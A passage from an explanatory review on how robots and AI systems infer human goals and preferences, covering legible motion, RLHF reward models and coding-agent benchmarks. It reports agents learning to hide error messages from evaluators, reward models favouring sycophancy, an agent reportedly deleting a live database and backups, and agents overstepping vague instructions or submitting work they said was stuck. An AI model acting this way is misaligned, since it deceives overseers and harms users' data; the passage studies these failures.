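Signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing. All three robots that signalled a passing side settled the encounter significantly earlier, but only the two that adapted to the walker seemed more competent. The robots that signalled a side also did more to avoid a collision, so clearer signals alone don't explain these results. The best evidence for signalling itself is that the robot that chose a side at random still settled the encounter earlier, even though it often chose the less conventional side.

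An observer looking along the table from the right-hand end sees the two cups almost in line and the robot's swing mainly as a change in depth. This observer may therefore learn very little from a motion that helps someone facing the robot. As a remedy, *SLOT-V* (2022) describes projecting the path and the possible goals into the observer's view before calculating legibility.

Attention matters as well as position. In a second study, Goyal and colleagues had 45 other people listen to a recording and answer questions about it on a phone while walking. The two adaptive robots still settled encounters earlier than the one that signalled nothing, at 2.35 and 1.78 seconds compared with 0.81. But the walkers no longer rated the robots differently. They may have responded to the motion without thinking much about what the robot intended.

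### How far a motion can depart from the expected one

In the two-cup example, if the robot's hand were 10 cm forward and two metres to the right, the formula would give the right-hand cup a probability of 99.3 per cent. A real observer would probably think the robot was broken or wanted something else. The formula can't represent either possibility because it divides all the probability between the two cups, which builds the robot's own closed-world assumption into its model of the observer.

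In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) prove that in some cases maximizing the legibility score makes the motion more and more unpredictable without limit. They therefore set a maximum level of unpredictability, and the program looks for the most legible motion within it. They call the set of allowed motions a trust region, because the model of the observer can be trusted only there.

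To find a suitable limit, they showed people a dot moving towards one of two goals, with seven different cost limits, and used 297 responses. Legibility rose at first and was highest at a limit of 40. Beyond that it didn't fall significantly, even at 320, although they had expected it to. But most people who saw the most exaggerated motion either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so they could learn little from the score about the middle of the motion.

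They then showed 90 people only the first half of a motion. People were most confident of the right goal when the limit was 40, and less confident with the straight path or a limit of 320 (p = 0.03). With a limit of 320, they also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The figure of 40 applies only to this scene and this way of measuring cost. The researchers suggest learning the limit from users or adjusting it to how ambiguous the scene is.

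### When a person teaches a robot

A person who shows a robot how to do a task may also exaggerate. The robot then has to decide whether the person is literal, just pursuing the objective, or pedagogic, choosing actions that teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption is worse. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of human it assumes.

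In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to make the point. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot at first thinks the two rules equally probable, then sees someone take the pavement:

| Robot | Probability that grass is forbidden |
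|---|---|
| Literal | 67% |
| Pedagogic | 100% |

The literal robot is less sure than it should be when the person is pedagogic. If the person is literal, the pedagogic robot becomes certain that they aren't allowed on the grass. The walk barely supports that conclusion, because half of the literal people who are allowed on the grass would also take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the less costly one in any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the order is:

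1. Pedagogic human with pedagogic robot
2. Pedagogic human with literal robot
3. Literal human with literal robot
4. Literal human with pedagogic robot

The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second does at least as well as the third because the pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human.

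The proof assumes that each robot has an exact model of the human it expects. Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly, and earned two cents a point. Half the instructions mentioned only the person's own points. The others said that a learner would see the demonstration and that the learner's points would count too.

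As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although this difference was not significant. One reason may be that people teach in different ways. Only 70 per cent of the teachers fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, this much variation cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal robot's, but the pedagogic robot was still more accurate. Real teachers must therefore also have departed from the model in other ways.

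A model that predicts the teacher's actions better may not be better at inferring the goal. Milli and Dragan compare two models of the human in a small example with nine observed actions. The actions are four times as probable under the first model as under the second, but the joint posterior probability of the true goals is 12.5 per cent under the first and 14.8 per cent under the second. The first model's advantage comes from an action that only one goal could produce, so predicting that action better doesn't help to identify the goal. The second model is better on the ambiguous action.

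### Planning around an observer's beliefs

A reach is a single motion, but an actor may also want to make a longer plan legible. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, extend the Markov decision process for this purpose. They add a list of types the actor might be, such as an actor with goal A or goal B, and a function B that gives the observer's assumed beliefs after any sequence of states and actions. The reward can then depend on these beliefs:

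value = expected sum of γᵗ × R(state, action, B(history up to t)) over all steps t

For a legible actor, R is higher when the observer is more certain of the true goal. Other choices of R produce an actor that hides its goal or shows what it can do.

In one example, the actor stacks lettered blocks to spell "ARMS", but the observer thinks the word could be "RAMS". The efficient first move is to take the S off the pile, which fits either word. The legible actor instead starts by putting the R on the A, which would make "RAMS" harder to build.

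An odd move can still be evidence for a goal. For example, an actor in a maze moves south to show that it is heading for A and not B. The observer expects this move about 8 per cent of the time if the goal is A and 5 per cent if it is B, so the odds for A rise to 1.6 to 1. But an actor choosing at random among the nine available actions would move south 11 per cent of the time. If the observer also considers a random actor, the move is stronger evidence for random action than for either goal. When Miura and Zilberstein include this possibility and penalize the actor for seeming random, it makes a smaller detour. The penalty has a similar effect to the trust region, but the actor can weigh it against the benefits of being clear.

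The function B usually models an observer who doesn't know that the actor is trying to influence the observer's beliefs. This assumption can fail badly when the actor is deceptive. If the actor heads for Y to hide that it wants X, an observer who expects deception may infer X. B can include such reasoning, but the actor still has to know how suspicious the observer is.

Sometimes no path makes the goal clear enough. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example with five goals, three of which lie in the same direction. The actor can also send messages about a goal's colour or shape. It first walks far enough to rule out one of the green goals, then sends "green", which leaves two, and then "square", which leaves one. Sending "green" at the start would have left three. The plan works only if the observer takes the messages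 to mean what the actor intends.

Finding the best plan is hard because the reward depends on everything the observer has seen, not just on the current state. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, so the researchers use a search that samples possible futures. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the approach to observers who see only part of what happens. In simulations, its legible plans scored significantly better than plans that ignored the observer. These tests use the same observer model that the planner assumes, so they can't reveal a second-order mismatch.

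### Showing a user what the robot has inferred

Legible motion can also show a person which goal a robot has inferred for them. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study robots that help people control an arm with a joystick. The robot infers which object the user wants and moves towards it. If two objects lie in almost the same direction, the user can't tell which one the robot has inferred. Their robot therefore favours movements that would be much more probable if the user wanted the inferred object than if the user wanted any other.

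In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred:

| Weight on legibility | Correct answers | Collaboration rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 4.25 |
| Medium | 96% | 7.00 |
| High | 99% | 6.95 |

Without legible motion, people did little better than guessing. The high setting was slightly clearer than the medium one, but some people found it too assertive and preferred the medium.

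Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, they used the joystick 27 per cent less, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. They also rated the arm more intuitive, at 8.25 out of 10 compared with 5.08.

Clear motion should also help a user notice when the robot has inferred the wrong object, but Liu and colleagues didn't directly test cases where the robot was confident in the wrong inference. In those cases, their robot would take more control and move clearly towards the wrong object, so the user might see the mistake sooner but find it harder to correct.

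## Reward models trained on human judgements

Developers of language models mostly infer what people want from a simple behaviour, choosing between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an evaluator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

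In this case, the evaluator is the actor and their choice is the behaviour. The reward model is the observer's conclusion about what the evaluator values.

### The logistic preference formula

The usual behavioural model is the Boltzmann formula with a choice set of two. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives

P(evaluator picks A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B))]

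Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) turns this into

P(evaluator picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [r(A) − r(B)]))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper, the probability that an evaluator picks A over B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Training estimates the rewards from the evaluators' choices. With β at 1, if evaluators pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's estimated reward is 1 higher than B's.

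Evaluators' choices show only how two answers compare, not whether both were good or both were bad. This does no harm in itself, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that enough comparisons determine the best policy if the formula relating scores to choices is correct and evaluators see everything.

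The developer supplies both answers, so a wrong choice set is less of a danger here than in the peanut example. But the formula assumes that the evaluator knows everything that affects an answer's value, such as whether the facts are right and the code works. It also assumes that all evaluators share one reward function that stays the same across comparisons, and that their mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in value grows. Developers typically use the same β for every person and every question.

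### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong movement.

Lang and colleagues model such evaluators by keeping the logistic formula but replacing the value of each option with the value the evaluator expects it to have, given what they saw. If the training program still uses the standard formula, it learns how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator. An AI system trained on the result maximizes the apparent value of its behaviour instead of the true value.

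The evaluator's overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value falls short. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to the truly best policy:

- In deceptive inflation, the system's apparent value is higher and so is the evaluator's average overestimation error.
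- In overjustification, the evaluator's average underestimation error is lower, but so is the system's true value. An example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one failure must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best, the truly best policy doesn't look best, and the same events always look the same to the evaluator. This follows because apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a policy that looks better but is worse must increase the overestimation or reduce the underestimation.

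In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent first installs a graphics driver, which adds 1 to its reward. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Success adds another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 instead. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

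Suppose first that the CUDA installation works half the time, and that an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a hidden failure. Suppose next that it works only 10 per cent of the time and that the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90 per cent. The average values are:

| What the agent does after the driver | True value, 50% case | Apparent value, 50% case | True value, 10% case | Apparent value, 10% case |
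|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50 per cent, a log that doesn't mention CUDA looks worth −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A logged failure looks worth −4, so the agent learns through RLHF to hide failures, although logging them is truly better. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation of 1.5. The agent would learn to log its errors only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83 per cent. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents, the agents switched behaviour where the theory predicted.

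In the 10 per cent case, the agent should stop after installing the driver, but stopping looks worse to such a suspicious evaluator than a risky attempt with full logs. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to make the attempt, which is overjustification.

An ideal Bayesian evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy would judge its average value correctly. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since real evaluators have to guess how often the agent hides things.

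### What modelling the evaluator's beliefs recovers

If the program is given what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, it can search for rewards that explain the evaluator's choices under those beliefs. It can then recover the true values, apart from a constant and any differences that would never affect a choice. Lang and colleagues call these differences the ambiguity.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices show only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how probable the evaluator thinks each is. If the evaluator thinks them equally probable, rewards of 10 for both fit the choices, but so do 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. In the 50 per cent case, the second pair of rewards would give the installation that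 hides errors a value of 8 and the one with normal logging a value of −1.5. Even with a correct model of the evaluator, the program could therefore train the agent to hide its failures.

Other tasks leave no ambiguity. In one, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a Python library. A successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log unless the agent asks for extra detail. Under the standard method, the agent learned to skip NumPy when the evaluator was trusting and to produce unwanted detail when the evaluator was suspicious. A program that modelled the evaluator's beliefs learned the best policy in both cases.

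Across four simulated cases from the two tasks, the standard method never found the best policy and the belief-aware method found it three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the choices in that case left some ambiguity. They also prove that without such ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. The multiplier can be large, as it can in Hong and colleagues' linear bound.

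### Beliefs about features

No evaluator assigns probabilities to every sequence of events that might have produced a log. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security vulnerability:

evaluator's rating = sum of (believed strength of each feature × reward for that feature)

The true value is the same sum calculated with the real strengths. The theory mostly assumes that evaluators can give such ratings as numbers, which provide more information than a choice between two answers.

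Suppose working code is worth 2 to the evaluator and a vulnerability is worth −5. The evaluator rates a working program at 2 because they miss its vulnerability. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program, their ratings contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and a reward function that assigns vulnerabilities a positive value fits the ratings equally well.

Now suppose the evaluator notices the vulnerability in a second working program and rates that program −3. An observer who knows which vulnerability the evaluator missed can work out that each one lowers a program's value by 5. An observer who assumes the evaluator noticed both has to reconcile ratings of 2 and −3 for programs with the same features. If this observer has learned from other programs that working code is worth 2, averaging the two ratings leads them to estimate that a vulnerability lowers the value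 by only 2.5.

Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the real features of everything the system might do are weighted sums of the features the evaluator believed they saw. Evaluators must think they see each kind of flaw that matters in at least one example, but they don't have to understand every example.

The observer doesn't need the evaluator's exact belief model either. It can use a broader one that reproduces the true values and the ratings for every reward function the evaluator might have, provided that the broader model leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a language model's internal representations. A second version of the language model, perhaps an earlier, less capable one or the same model instructed to think like a typical evaluator, would stand in for the evaluator and have the same blind spots. A program would fit rewards to the ratings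 using the second version's representations, then apply those rewards to the first version's representations.

They have not tested this, and they call imitating human blind spots the most speculative part. An instruction may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the code internally. The proposal is simpler when the evaluator misses something only because it wasn't on the screen. In that case, the program can train the reward model on exactly what the evaluator saw, then apply the model to the full record.

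### Errors that average out and errors that don't

One argument for keeping the simple formula is that developers can collect so many choices that evaluators' mistakes mostly cancel out, provided the mistakes are independent and not biased in one direction. If two answers are equally good, the share of evaluators who prefer the first has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 judgements and half a point with 10,000. Better instructions might also bring evaluators closer to what the formula assumes, and Lang and Forré mention 2025 research by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues on influencing evaluators for this purpose.

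Collecting more judgements doesn't remove an error that evaluators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider evaluators whose working conditions, such as long exposure to distressing material, make them favour comforting answers. Suppose this affects 20 per cent of judgements and raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. Evaluators will then choose the comforting answer over an equally good one in 53 per cent of comparisons, however many people the developer hires.

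At β = 1, a 53 per cent share implies a reward difference of about 0.12. Training the language model can magnify this, because in theory it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers. Nobody has measured whether strain shifts evaluators' preferences this way.

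Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200 and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent evaluators.

Balancing the set of questions may not prevent sycophancy either. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses evaluators who prefer answers that agree with the user. If half the users support a policy and half oppose it, these evaluators favour neither side overall, but the reward model can still learn to reward agreement. The paper conjectures that the effect is stronger when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers.

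Reward models can also acquire preferences that evaluators don't have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers and compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models. The models' preferences differed from the majority view in 39.4 per cent of comparisons on average, and in more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. The pairs were designed to expose these biases, so the figures don't measure the error rate on ordinary answers.

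In the training data, evaluators chose an answer with jargon over one without it only 54.4 per cent of the time. They may have chosen many of these answers for other qualities that happened to accompany the jargon, in which case the reward model learned to reward the wrong feature. More data of the same kind would repeat the pattern.

Training on better data can reduce the disagreement. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost, disagreement with the majority of people fell, but only to 32.5 per cent of comparisons. This method also requires developers to know which features to target. Replacing the human evaluators with language models could make the problem worse. The three language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about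 50 per cent for people.

### Lowering β for doubtful comparisons

The proposal by Horter and colleagues to lower β for judgements that look biased is aimed at errors with a common direction. Their language-model judge estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

so β is close to 1 for choices that seem reliable and close to 0 for those that seem biased. θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around that point. The estimate depends on the answer the person chose as well as on the question, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps a high β.

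The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, with simulated choices instead of real evaluators. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a biased one and generated three choices of the biased answer for every choice of the correct one. They trained reward models on these choices, and then used each reward model to train a small language model, Mistral-7B:

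| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| RLHF with β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| RLHF with β adjusted for each choice | 67.6% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, since they only rescale the inferred rewards. When β varies, one correct choice can outweigh three biased ones if its β is more than three times as high as theirs. Lowering β for the biased choices reduces their influence, but the behavioural model still doesn't describe the bias correctly. A Boltzmann-rational evaluator with any positive β picks the better answer more often than the worse one, while these simulated evaluators picked the worse one more often.

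The method needs a lot of information in advance. The researchers chose k and θ using a validation set with known correct answers. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. Above all, the judge has to be able to detect the bias. The adjusted method beat the fixed one by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge's accuracy was above 85 per cent, but gained at most 1 point on the four where it was below 55 per cent.

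In another test, the correct and biased answers were chosen equally often, so the choices did not indicate which answer was right. The model trained with adjusted β still answered correctly 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for fixed β. The extra information must have come from the judge, which identified the biased answer in 82.2 per cent of validation pairs, so a developer with a judge this reliable could use it directly to pick the right answer.

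## Assistants that infer what a user wants

A reward model estimates what evaluators tend to prefer across many requests. An assistant also has to use a single request, which may be only a few words long, to work out what a particular user wants. Here the user is the actor, the request is the behaviour and the assistant is the observer.

Intent inference means using a request, its context and the user's past behaviour to work out what outcome the user wants and what they would permit. That outcome is the user's goal. Unstated constraints are conditions the outcome has to meet that the user didn't mention. The assistant's authority is the range of actions the user allows it to take.

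Suppose a woman asks an assistant to "clean up this folder". The folder holds a finished report, 30 old drafts, some interview recordings, a subfolder called "old", and a few files that belong to a colleague. Her goal is to find the report quickly. She would also want to keep the recordings, an unstated constraint. She would let the assistant move her own files, but not permanently delete anything or touch her colleague's files.

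An assistant can infer the user's goal correctly and still pursue it in a way that causes harm or that it has no permission for. Deleting everything except the report makes the report easy to find but destroys the recordings. Sorting the colleague's files into subfolders may suit everyone, but she never gave the assistant permission. A request usually makes the goal clearer than the limits on what the assistant may do, because people rarely list what they would forbid.

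*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the company PocketOS in which an AI agent reportedly deleted the company's live database and backups while working on a task in a test environment. The user had meant the task to stay within the test environment, but nothing in the instruction enforced that limit. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended, and the company had no settled explanation.

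### From Lumière to language models

Microsoft's Lumière project was an early attempt to infer what users wanted. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumiere Project*, built Bayesian models that inferred software users' needs from their background, actions and queries, and allowed for goals that change over time. To provide help, the project combined these probabilities with utilities, which are numbers for how much an outcome is worth. Horvitz notes that Lumière prototypes became the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. Someone had to build the possible needs into such a model, so it could not infer a need that had been left out, as with the woman who bought a gun for target practice.

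Language models have no written plan library. A model asked to list reasons for buying a gun can easily include target practice, so in this sense it does not make the closed-world assumption. But a model that can list a goal may not consider it when interpreting a particular request. An assistant that goes straight from a request to an action may consider only one interpretation, as if it had a plan library with a single entry.

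*EgoUseBench* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It includes 28 tasks in which a request could refer to more than one item on a website. The model Terra chose the right item in 23 of them. In 20 of those 23, at least two readings that called for different choices were still open when it chose. For Gemini, the figure was 18 of 21. Blind guesses between two items would be right only about half the time, so the models were probably good at judging which reading was more natural. A test that scored only the final choice would not show that the models had often chosen before settling which reading was right.

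### What language models assume about people's choices

Language models have no written behavioural model either, so researchers have to infer a model's assumptions about people from its predictions. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems. Each problem offered a pair of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They compared the predictions with the choices people had actually made and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability).

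| Predictions or choices | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, answering at once | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's real choices | 1 | 0.48 |

Reasoning brought GPT-4-Turbo's predictions much closer to the rule, but hardly any closer to people's actual choices. The results were similar when the researchers asked what share of people would choose each gamble, instead of asking for a single prediction, so the format of the question can't explain most of this effect. It might explain part of it, because if 60 per cent of people choose a gamble, the best single prediction is that gamble every time, which makes people look more consistent than they are. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead,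 its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

Liu, Geng and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They adapted a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people ranked 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet when the alternative was two others is stronger evidence than taking it when there was no alternative. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's and at 0.95 with that of a rational model based on the Boltzmann formula. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlations were 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with rational models.

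GPT-4o therefore interprets choices much as people do, and people tend to interpret one another as nearly rational. This may make a model's conclusions seem sensible to its users. The experiment doesn't show whether those conclusions are accurate, because it compared GPT-4o's inferences with people's inferences, not with what the choosers wanted. An assistant that assumes people are more rational than they are has in effect set β too high, and will treat a careless or habitual choice as a firm preference.

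Researchers have since tested newer models, with mixed results. In the "beauty contest" game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fraction of the group's average, such as two-thirds, wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of one another would all pick 0, but most people pick higher numbers. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models overestimated how rational and strategic human players are.

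*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on games, surveys and personality questions. In the beauty contest game against recorded human players, no model won more than 17 per cent of its sessions. This figure is hard to interpret because the chance of winning depends on the number of players and a model can lose for many reasons.

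Their comparison of how much predictions vary is more informative. Averaged over nine tasks, the standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's predictions was 53 per cent of the human figure, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Centaur-70B, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93 per cent but ranked only 18th of 20 at predicting individuals. The leading general models therefore underestimate how much people differ, which is a different mistake from overestimating how rational they are. An assistant that underestimates these differences will tend to misread unusual users.

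Other studies look at the choices models make for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximizer, while people's choices correlated at only 0.14. The human figure is low partly because gambles of this kind bring out people's departures from expected-value maximization. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models that reason before answering maximize expected gains by default. Neither result directly shows what a model expects of a user.

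The errors can also make people seem less like selfish maximizers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used language models as stand-ins for people in a public goods game, where the group does best if everyone contributes but each player does best by keeping their money, so a selfish maximizer would contribute nothing. People's contributions fell over time, while the models' stayed flat or rose.

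### One request under three wrong assumptions

An assistant that correctly infers that the woman wants a tidy folder can still do serious damage if it is wrong about her options, her beliefs or how carefully she acts:

| Mismatch | What the assistant assumes | What is true | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | She used to delete old drafts although she could have archived them | Her old computer had no room for an archive | Deletes the 30 drafts |
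| Beliefs | She knows that the recordings have no backup | She thinks a backup exists, but it stopped in March | Deletes the only copies when she says they can go |
| Mistakes | She files carefully, so she has finished with everything in "old" | She dragged a signed contract there by accident | Deletes the contract |

The first mistake has the same structure as the peanut example. With the same numbers, three past deletions give odds of 403 to 1 that she prefers deleting to archiving, even though deletions she couldn't avoid are no evidence of her preference.

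In the second case, her instruction makes sense only given a false belief, like the request from Pollack's mail user. A helpful assistant would tell her that the backup had stopped. An assistant that assumes she already knows will infer that she is willing to lose the recordings.

The assistant can also make the opposite mistake in the third case. If it expects her to misfile things, it may move the contract from "old" back to her current files, when she had put it in "old" because it had expired. The assistant can't determine from the contract's location whether she misfiled it or put it there on purpose, but the date on the contract might settle the question.

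### How often agents guess and how often they ask

Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on vague requests of this kind. Their benchmark has 69 software-operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each comes in 32 versions that differ in how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran in Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, programs that let a model execute commands. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

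| Program and model | Did only what the user intended | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent stopped without asking, for example after describing a plan. When agents acted, they overstepped between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of the time, depending on the program and model. DeepSeek-v4 completed the most tasks correctly and also overstepped the most, because it acted in 83 per cent of its runs.

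Vagueness about the target hurt the agents' performance most. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9 per cent of their actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with 8.6 per cent when it used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several things. Agents were about as likely to act when a mistake would have stayed contained (65.5 per cent of runs) as when it would have spread or been irreversible (64.0 per cent).

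The program a model runs in also affects how often it asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to do so. Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation prompts and deliberately made most of the instructions vague, so these figures don't predict how often accidents happen in ordinary use. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, so their results may not hold for larger ones.

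Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured what asking can achieve with larger models. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. An agent could get each piece back by asking a simulated colleague a relevant question. They kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The table shows how often models solved a database task in at least one of three attempts:

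| Model | Given all the information | Had to decide when to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

On the programming tasks, the four models solved 67 to 85 per cent when given all the information, but none solved more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask for some of it. The drop is steep because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 61 per cent chance of asking about each of four independent gaps, it will ask about all four only 14 per cent of the time.

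The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45 per cent of one class of failures it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Trinh and colleagues point out that neither training for task completion nor preference training penalizes an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. It received a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the trained model found more gaps, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and solved more of the tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other type. Models can therefore learn when to ask, at least where a relevant question always gets a correct answer.

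Several other benchmarks have similar results. In *AmbiBench* (2026), the phone agent AutoGLM completed 65.2 per cent of tasks when requests were detailed and none when they were ambiguous. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models had difficulty distinguishing complete instructions from incomplete ones, but that interacting with the user improved their performance on incomplete ones by up to 74 per cent. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details an agent could find in the user's history from those only the user knows, and the best agent asked for only 44.3 per cent of the latter.

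### When the user doesn't know the answer

Asking helps only if the user can answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so a retry would charge customers twice. If the agent asks whether to add the retry, the owner will say yes.

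In 100 real sessions with coding agents, researchers found that 56 per cent of users' first instructions left out something that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later requirements from the project.

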